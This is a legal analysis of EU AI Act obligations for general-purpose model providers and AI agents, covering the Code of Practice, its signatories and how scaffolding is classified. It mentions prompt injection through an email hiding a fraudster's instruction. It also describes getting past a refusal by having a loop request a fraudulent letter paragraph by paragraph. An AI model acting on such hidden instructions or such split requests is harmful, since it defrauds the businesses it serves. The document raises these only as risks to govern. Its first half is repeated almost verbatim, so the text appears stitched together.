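# EU duties on general-purpose AI models and the 2025 Code of Practice as applied to AI agents

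## What does the AI Act ask of model providers, and where do agents come in?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. It applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based.

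The Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. A model is the trained core that turns an input into an output, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. A system is a model with further components added, such as a chat window. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings through tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. For most agents, one company trained the model and another built the agent around it, and the Act gives each company different duties.

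### Models and systems

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended use and attached duties to the risky ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations. The member states' governments then wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and the European Parliament wanted duties for what it called foundation models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the Act handles agents, describes the resulting framework for models, now Chapter V of the Act, as a late addition, distinct from the framework for systems.

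Other parts of the Act cover AI systems. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 sets transparency duties. The heaviest obligations, in Chapter III, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by listed EU product-safety laws, or if its provider intends it for use in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education and the administration of justice.

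Chapter V relies on the definition of a general-purpose AI model in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

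Every provider of such a model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in their wording of July 2026:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
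- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the duties on documentation and on information for system builders, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on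 the Code of Practice. The Commission can also designate a model as one with systemic risk on other grounds. Providers of these models have further duties under Article 55. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises these as notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating the risks, and reporting serious incidents.

A "provider" is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider". According to the Austrian regulator RTR, this applies whether the model is the company's own or someone else's, so a model developer that also sells a finished agent is both a model provider and a downstream provider. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, but a person who uses an agent privately, for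 instance to book a holiday, is not a deployer.

Only one of the four duties in Article 53, the duty to inform system builders, is owed directly to the company that makes an agent. The European Commission says a main reason for regulating models is that downstream providers need to understand a model well to integrate it and meet their own obligations.

### What an agent consists of

Suppose a small software firm sells other businesses an agent that reads and pays their suppliers' invoices. The firm has not trained a model itself. It uses another developer's model through an API, an interface that lets the firm's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's replies. The firm has given the agent three tools: an email account, a browser and a connection to a payment service.

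When an invoice arrives by email, the firm's control loop, an ordinary program, calls the model repeatedly until the job is finished. It first sends the model the firm's standing instructions ("match every invoice to an order before you pay it"), a description of the available tools, and the email itself. The model cannot open an attachment or move money itself, so it replies with a structured request, called a function call, to have the attachment opened. The loop carries out the request, adds the result to the text it sent before, and calls the model again.

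Next, the model may request access to the browser to find the order on the supplier's website, and then to the agent's memory, where the agent saved the supplier's bank details a month ago. If everything matches, the model requests a payment. Permissions, the limits the firm has set in its software, determine whether money leaves the account. For example, payments under 500 euros might go through at once, while larger ones wait for a clerk.

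Under the Act, the model developer is the model provider, the software firm is both a downstream provider and the provider of the finished system, and the business that runs the agent in its accounts department is the deployer. The developer supplied only the model. The firm wrote or connected the scaffolding, which consists of the instructions, loop, memory, tools and permissions. The Act has no express rule on whether scaffolding can ever count as part of the model.

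If the agent pays a forged invoice, the model may have followed an instruction that a fraudster hid in the email. The firm may also have set the payment limit too high, or the customer's clerk may have stopped reading what he approved. The developer does not know the payment limit, the firm does not know how the developer trained the model to treat hidden instructions, and the customer probably knows neither. This example supports the argument by Gardhouse and colleagues that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

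Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested the model as an agent by having it run a small vending machine in its office, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. Months later Anthropic repeated the trial with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices were much better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These trials are anecdotal and were not carefully measured. Still, the same model and scaffolding produced different results at the two sites, which suggests that even complete information about a model will leave an agent builder with a good deal to find out.

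### The Commission's view of agents

The Act does not define an agent. In a short FAQ entry, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission finds the term too loosely used to draw a sharp boundary, but sees broad agreement that an agent at least takes in input from its environment, processes it, and executes actions that may affect that environment, for example by issuing function calls. Some people reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several agents, though that usage is not settled either.

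Legally, agents are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act". An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model. It will also typically count as an AI system, because it usually has an interface, which is a system component. The Commission considers the existing definitions of system and model sufficient, so the rules for both apply. This reading fits Article 3, which describes an AI system as working with "varying levels of autonomy" and producing outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that pays invoices meets that description.

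Among the Act's rules for AI systems, the Commission singles out the Article 5 bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. These bans may require designers to build safeguards into their agents. Since 2 August 2026, the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Agents in high-risk areas will have to meet the Chapter III requirements once they apply.

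The Commission writes that a model's autonomy or tool use can determine whether the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model, and that providers of such models must consider autonomous capabilities and agentic use when they manage risk.

This leaves few system-level duties for the invoice agent. Paying invoices does not appear to fall under any of the Annex III areas, so the firm would probably owe none of the high-risk duties. It would still owe some transparency if the agent writes to suppliers' staff, and it must avoid the banned practices. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. The model provider's duties therefore matter relatively more for agents of this sort.

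The Commission calls the considerations in its FAQ entry "only preliminary at this stage", and an FAQ entry does not bind a court. The AI Office is monitoring developments and may develop strategies for agent risks if it sees the need. It has also issued a tender, one lot of which covers evaluating the safety and security of agents.

The EU legislature has since referred to agentic AI in the Digital Omnibus, the amending act of July 2026 officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The act added a list of codes that describe which kinds of AI system a conformity assessment body is competent to check. One code covers generative systems, including those that use general-purpose models. Another covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". If the Commission is right that agents typically contain a general-purpose model, most of them would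 already fall under the code for generative systems, which fits poorly with listing agentic AI as a technology the other codes don't cover. The list only classifies assessors' competences and creates no duties for agent builders, so it doesn't undermine the Commission's reading.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Articles 53 and 55 are short and leave room for doubt about what "a good understanding" of a model or adequate risk mitigation means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to clarify this. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it over three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants. The Commission insists that the Code creates no obligations of its own and only offers a way to meet those in the Act.

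The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out the code's three chapters and lists its signatories. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the few providers of systemic-risk models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each measure. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form for each model, keep it current and store it for ten years. The Copyright chapter covers lawful web crawling, rightsholders' wishes and a contact point for complaints. In the much longer Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to writing a risk framework, evaluating the model, deciding against explicit criteria whether its risks are acceptable, and sending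 the AI Office a report before release.

In early September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list; Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that it had announced its refusal before the first signatures came in. (Meta did sign a different code in 2026, as the European Commission records, on marking AI-generated content. The two are easy to confuse.)

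The European Commission's list of full signatories to the Code of Practice has shrunk from 28 in April 2026 to 21. Eight signatories, none of them a large model developer, have left the list and one has joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures, though signatories may withdraw at any time.

xAI's choice has a consequence for agent builders. The chapter it signed is addressed to the regulator's worries about the most capable models, and the Transparency chapter, which it left out, is the one that organises what agent builders receive. xAI still owes them the information under Article 53. It has to show by other means that it provides it.

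Signing the Code simplifies a provider's supervision. The Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and signatories benefit from "increased trust" (European Commission, 2025). A provider that does not sign must report its own measures and is expected to explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits only for that chapter. Signatories also sit on a task force chaired by the AI Office, and the task force first met at the end of January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*).

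### What adherence proves

The Code's drafters wrote that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Some commentators have made a stronger claim, that the Code gives its signatories a presumption of conformity. In EU product law, this means that a company following the right standard counts as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise. *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, states that there is no such presumption.

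The text of the Act supports the modest reading. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard (a technical standard from the European standards bodies) exists. Only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess.

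Article 56 could have caused confusion about whether following a code gives a provider a presumption of conformity. As the European Commission described Article 56(6) before the Omnibus, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate, and the Commission could then approve it by an implementing act that gave it general validity across the EU. The talk of a presumption may have started there, although general validity is a different thing. The Omnibus has removed the Commission's power to approve codes, and Recital 41 gives the reason: such codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital is not binding by itself, but this one agrees with the operative wording of Article 53(4), so I see no serious argument left that following a code gives a presumption.

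## What does the AI Act ask of model providers, and where do agents come in?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. It applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based.

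The Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. A model is the trained core that turns an input into an output, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. A system is a model combined with other components, such as a chat window. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings through tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. For most agents, one company trained the model and another built the agent around it, and the two have different duties under the Act.

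### Models and systems

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended use and attached duties to the risky ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations. The member states' governments then wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and the European Parliament wanted duties for what it called foundation models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the Act handles agents, describes the resulting framework for models, now Chapter V of the Act, as a late addition distinct from the framework for systems.

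Other parts of the Act cover AI systems. Article 5 bans certain practices and Article 50 sets transparency duties. The heaviest obligations, in Chapter III, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by listed EU product-safety laws, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas in Annex III, including education and the administration of justice.

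Chapter V relies on the definition of a general-purpose AI model in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

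Every provider of such a model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in their wording of July 2026:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
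- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the duties to document the model and to give information to system builders. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

Under the AI Act, systemic risk is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according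 to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code of Practice. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds. Under the further duties in Article 55, which the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises, the provider must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents.

A "provider" is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider". The Austrian regulator RTR points out that this applies whether the model comes from outside or from the company's own laboratory, so a model developer that also sells a finished agent holds both roles. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A person who uses an agent privately, for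 instance to book a holiday, is not a deployer.

Only one of the four duties in Article 53, the duty to inform system builders, is owed directly to the company that makes an agent. The European Commission considers this information crucial because downstream providers need to understand a model well to integrate it and meet their own obligations.

### What an agent consists of

Suppose a small software firm sells other businesses an agent that reads and pays their suppliers' invoices. The firm did not train a model itself. It uses one through an API, an interface that lets its software send text to the model developer's servers and receive the model's replies. The firm has given the agent three tools: an email account, a browser and a connection to a payment service.

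When an invoice arrives by email, the firm's control loop, an ordinary program, calls the model repeatedly until the job is finished. It first sends the model a text containing the firm's standing instructions ("match every invoice to an order before you pay it"), a description of the available tools, and the email. The model cannot open the attachment or move money itself, so it replies with a structured request, called a function call, to open the attachment. The loop carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

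Next, the model may request use of the browser to find the order on the supplier's website, and then request the supplier's bank details, which the agent saved in its memory a month ago. If everything matches, it requests a payment. Permissions, which are limits the firm has set in its software, determine whether the money leaves the account. For example, the firm might let payments under 500 euros go through at once and hold larger ones for a clerk.

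Under the Act, the model developer is the model provider, the software firm is a downstream provider and so the provider of the finished system, and the business that runs the agent in its accounts department is the deployer. The developer supplied only the model, while the firm wrote or connected the scaffolding, which consists of the instructions, loop, memory, tools and permissions. Whether scaffolding can ever count as part of the model is a separate question.

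If the agent pays a forged invoice, the model may have followed an instruction that a fraudster hid in the email, the firm may have set the payment limit too high, or the customer's clerk may have stopped reading what he approved. The developer does not know the payment limit, the firm does not know how the developer trained the model to treat hidden instructions, and the customer probably knows neither. This example supports Gardhouse and colleagues' argument that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

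Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had the model run a small vending machine in its office, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. Months later Anthropic repeated the trial with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices were much better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These are anecdotes from two sites, but the difference in results suggests that even complete information about a model will leave an agent builder with a good deal to find out.

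### The Commission's view of agents

The AI Act does not define an agent. In a short FAQ entry, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission finds that people use the term too inconsistently to draw a sharp boundary. It does see broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, takes in input from its environment, processes it, and takes actions that may affect that environment, for example through function calls. Some people reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several agents, but usage of that term has not settled either.

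Legally, agents are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act". An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model. It also typically counts as an AI system, because it usually has an interface, which is a system component. The Commission considers the existing definitions of system and model sufficient, so both sets of rules apply. This reading fits Article 3, which describes an AI system as operating with "varying levels of autonomy" and producing outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Software that pays invoices, for example, easily meets that description.

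For AI systems, the Commission highlights Article 5's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require an agent's designer to build in safeguards. Transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. Agents in high-risk areas will have to meet the Chapter III requirements once those start to apply. For models, the Commission writes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, and that providers of such models must cover autonomous capabilities and agentic use in their risk management.

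The firm using the invoice agent would probably have none of the high-risk duties, because paying invoices does not look like any of the Annex III areas. It must still avoid the banned practices, and it would have some transparency duties if the agent writes to suppliers' staff. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that most agents are AI systems, but not necessarily high-risk ones. For agents of this sort, the model provider's duties matter more because fewer duties apply to the system.

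The Commission calls the considerations in its FAQ entry "only preliminary at this stage", and an FAQ entry does not bind a court in any case. The AI Office is monitoring developments and may develop strategies for agent risks if it sees the need. It has also issued a tender with one lot for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

The EU legislature has since used the term "Agentic AI" itself, in the Digital Omnibus, the amending act of July 2026 (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). The act added a list of codes that describe which kinds of AI system a conformity assessment body is competent to check. One code covers generative systems, including those that use general-purpose models. Another covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". These two codes are hard to reconcile if the Commission is right that agents typically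 contain a general-purpose model, because most agents would then already fall under the code for generative systems. But the list only sorts the competences of assessors and creates no duties for anyone who builds agents, so it doesn't undermine the Commission's reading.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Articles 53 and 55 are short and can leave a provider unsure what "a good understanding" of a model or adequate risk mitigation means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting over three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants. The Commission insists that the Code creates no new obligations and only offers a way to meet those in the Act.

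The Code of Practice has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out along with the list of signatories. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers of systemic-risk models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through the measures one by one. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form for each model, keep it current and store it for ten years. The Copyright chapter covers lawful web crawling, the wishes of rightsholders and a contact point for complaints. Under the much longer Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to writing a risk framework, evaluating the model, using explicit criteria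 to decide whether its risks are acceptable, and sending the AI Office a report before release.

In early September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list; Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) noted that it had announced its refusal before the first signatures came out. (Meta did sign a different code in 2026, as the European Commission records, on the transparency of AI-generated content. The two are easy to confuse.)

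The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. Eight have since dropped off the list, none of them a large model developer, and one has joined. The Commission does not say on the page why the eight are gone, though signatories may withdraw at any time.

xAI's choice has a consequence for agent builders. The Transparency chapter, which it left out, is the one that organises what they receive. xAI still owes them the information under Article 53, but it has to show by other means that it provides it.

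Providers that sign the Code get simpler supervision. According to the European Commission (2025), enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and they benefit from "increased trust". A provider that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. Signatories also have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, which first met at the end of January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*).

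### What adherence proves

The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Some commentators have nevertheless described it as giving signatories a presumption of conformity, which in EU product law means that a company following the right standard counts as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise. The Technology's Legal Edge blog post *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) states that there is no such presumption.

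The text of the Act supports the modest reading. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until the European standards bodies have produced a harmonised technical standard. Only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess.

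The idea that following a code creates a presumption of conformity may have come from the older wording of Article 56(6). As the European Commission described that wording, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate, and the Commission could also approve it by an implementing act that gave it general validity within the EU. General validity is different from a presumption of conformity, and the Omnibus has removed the Commission's power to approve codes in this way. Recital 41 gives the reason, which is that such codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital is not binding by itself, but this one agrees with the operative wording of Article 53(4), so there is very little support for the opposite reading.

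Following the Code is still good evidence that a provider complies with the Act. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. But the Commission can find that a signatory broke the Act even if it followed the Code. If the model's developer is on the Commission's list of signatories, the invoice firm therefore has reason to expect decent documentation, but no guarantee that it is legally sufficient.

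### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and left the dates for models alone.

| Date | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models new to the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in the Annex III areas (originally August 2026) |
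| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU product-safety law |

A company that builds an agent to grade students, for example, doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. But if the agent runs on a newly released model, the model's developer can already be fined for withholding the information it must provide. If the model was released before August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to provide that information, which could leave the company only four months to use it before the high-risk requirements apply.

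## Is an agent's scaffolding part of the model or part of the system?

Scaffolding is part of the system. The AI Act's definitions leave little room for another answer, and an agent builder does not become a model provider by writing a control loop or connecting a tool. Providers of the most capable models still have to consider scaffolding, because the Code of Practice treats the software around a model as a factor in its risk. These positions are compatible for most agents, but hard to reconcile when the model provider runs the agent's tools on its own servers.

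### The definitions

Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as an interface. The European Commission relies on this recital when it classes most agents as systems.

An AI system under Article 3(1) has some autonomy and can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) treat autonomy as a separate element of the definition. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) mentions neither autonomy nor any effect on the surroundings. It applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (full wording printed with *Recital 100* on artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a model remains a model whether its developer offers it as a download, through an API or inside a finished product.

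Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. According to the European Commission's *Recital 100* page, this status depends on what the system can do once it contains the model. An agent that answers email, does research and books travel probably qualifies, while one that only pays invoices probably does not. Article 3(68) defines the downstream provider.

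The Act does not define "AI model" in general, and Article 3(63) defines only general-purpose AI models. This gap is common. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. They trace much of the vocabulary, including the Act's definition of a system, to the OECD, whose AI principles many governments have adopted. The OECD's 2024 memorandum uses "model" in several conflicting senses, and the OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system. EU lawmakers then attached legal duties to terms that were not designed for that purpose.

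Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects the parts. They decide whether something belongs to the model by asking whether it is a core component for producing outputs, whether training changes it, and whether it usually stays fixed after release. The model's weights meet this test. A system prompt, the builder's standing instructions to the model, fails because it contains no trained parameters, and so does a database that the system searches for relevant documents. By the same test, an agent's control loop, saved memories and permissions fall outside the model.

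This proposal has no legal force, but it is consistent with recital 97. An authority could apply it without much technical expertise by asking what the training produced.

### Who provides what in five common arrangements

When an API customer writes the scaffolding, as the invoice firm does in the earlier example, the customer is the provider of the agent and the developer is the provider of the model. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, in *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, read the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines to mean that a company that integrates a model without modifying it has only the duties for systems. *General-purpose AI models*, a summary of the final guidelines by the law firm CMS, confirms that the two providers can be different companies with duties at each level. A company that modifies a model can become a model provider, depending mainly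 on how much computing power the modification took, but writing instructions and a loop does not change the trained parameters.

A firm could add planning steps, memory and specialised tools that let a mediocre model do things it could not do before, and still have no duties under Chapter V. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* states that system providers and deployers are not subject to Articles 53 and 55 and should look to the rules for systems.

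**Tools that the model provider hosts.** Many developers sell tools along with access to the model. Typical ones are web search, code execution and computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. When the invoice agent uses the firm's own tools, the firm's loop carries out each function call. With a hosted search tool, the developer's servers run the search, add the results to the text and call the model again, perhaps several times, before the firm receives a reply. Part of the control loop has moved to the developer. (Computer use varies more, and the customer's software may still do the clicking.)

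The firm is still the provider of the invoice agent and the developer is still the provider of the model. It is less clear what else the developer provides. A search engine is not a general-purpose model, so it can only be a component of a system. An API alone does not turn a model into a system, because recital 97 counts APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market. But a model that comes with search, code execution and a loop has more than an API around it and seems to meet Sun and colleagues' definition of a system. If so, the developer is offering a general-purpose AI system for others to build into their own, a possibility Article 3(66) covers.

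The classification affects what a builder can demand from a provider. Under Article 25(2), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, the provider of an AI system must cooperate with a company that changes the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this cooperation includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system should not be adapted in this way. For example, a company might use a model with hosted tools to build an agent that grades students. It can ask for this cooperation if the model and tools together count as a system, but if they count only as a model, it is limited to the information that Article 53 gives to system builders.

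Official guidance does not answer this question. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published nothing specifically about autonomous tool use, and the Commission's FAQ entry on agents does not discuss hosted tools. The wording favours treating a model with hosted tools as a system, but a developer could reasonably argue that it sells a model with optional extras.

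A developer that sells an agent built on its own model, such as a coding agent, is a downstream provider under Article 3(68) as well as a model provider.

The developer cannot avoid the model duties by selling only the finished agent. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system or puts it into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, but only if the use does not affect people's rights and the model carries no systemic risk. A developer that uses a systemic-risk model in an agent for its own staff therefore cannot rely on the exception.

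If the product can serve many purposes, it is also a general-purpose AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under this draft, a developer that advertises an agent for any office task could have much heavier duties than the invoice firm.

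Some open-source projects publish only an agent's scaffolding, such as a loop, a memory store and connectors for common tools, and users supply their own access to a model. Such a framework is not a model, because it has no trained parameters. It does not seem to be an AI system either, because nothing in it infers outputs from inputs until someone connects a model. Its publisher is therefore not the provider of a model or a system. Whoever connects a model and places the result on the market under its own name is the provider of the resulting system.

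Article 53's exemption for open-source models is irrelevant here because it covers only models. The publisher's legal position may change if it ships a model with the framework or hosts a version for customers, because it is then offering something that works as a system.

Developers train models to recognise when a tool would help and to produce a correctly formatted request for it. This ability is in the parameters, so it belongs to the model, and developers are responsible for this ability even if they supply no tools. The tools themselves are outside the model. Sun and colleagues give the example of a game-playing program, in which the model produces probabilities for possible moves and the system around it makes the move. They criticise the OECD for writing in 2022 that models "interact" with environments, because the capacity to act lies in the system.

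Training can move a function from the scaffolding into the model. In the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet (2025) described an agent as a general-purpose model "with scaffolding added on top". His examples of scaffolding were access to external tools and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Builders used to prompt models for such reasoning, but developers now train models to do it unprompted, and the Code of Practice treats the chain of thought as belonging to a model version. If developers also train models to manage their own memory or divide up long tasks, the model provider will have to answer for more of what an agent does, even if the law does not change.

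### The Code's approach to the software around a model

In recital (b) of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues, 2025), signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant only for providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems". However, under the same recital, signatories who assess and mitigate systemic risks should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, how the surrounding system is built, what other programs may incorporate the model and how much computing power the model has when it runs.

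The recital's reason is that these things affect what the model does in the world, including whether its safety measures work. For example, a model may refuse to write a fraudulent letter when a user asks for the whole text, but may still write it for a loop that requests one harmless-looking paragraph at a time. A provider that tests only the single request would overestimate how well its safeguard works.

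According to the chapter's glossary entry on "model", one model may have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes, versions with different safety measures and "versions with access to different tools". When a signatory assesses systemic risk, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced and widely used ones. A model with hosted code execution and the same model without it are two versions of one model. If customers mostly use the version with code execution, the signatory cannot base its assessment only on the version without it.

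Under the entry, a version "with access to" a tool is still separate from the tool, though it is easy to read the entry as making tools part of the model. An appendix on model capabilities describes computer use as interaction with hardware or software "that is not part of the model itself". The glossary also begins with a rule that where Article 3 of the Act defines a term, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation, so the glossary could not have expanded the legal meaning of a general-purpose AI model.

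Several measures in the chapter put recital (b) into practice:

- The Model Report must include the system prompt, which on Sun and colleagues' test is not part of the model.
- The Model Report must also explain the provider's assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into systems.
- On request, a signatory gives the AI Office a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".
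- A signatory that offers or uses systems containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems.

A signatory must also evaluate the model with scaffolding and tools similar to those it expects to be used with the model. The last measure in the list matters most for a developer with its own agent product. Such a developer wrote the scaffolding and can see how the product behaves, so it cannot claim not to know, as it could with a customer's agent.

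### The strict and the functional reading

The texts support two readings of how far the model provider's duties extend. On a strict reading, the provider is responsible for the trained model and the information it must supply about that model, and the builder is responsible for all scaffolding. On a functional reading, scaffolding is still part of the builder's system, but the provider of a systemic-risk model must include foreseeable scaffolding in its risk assessment, though it does not have to build or control it.

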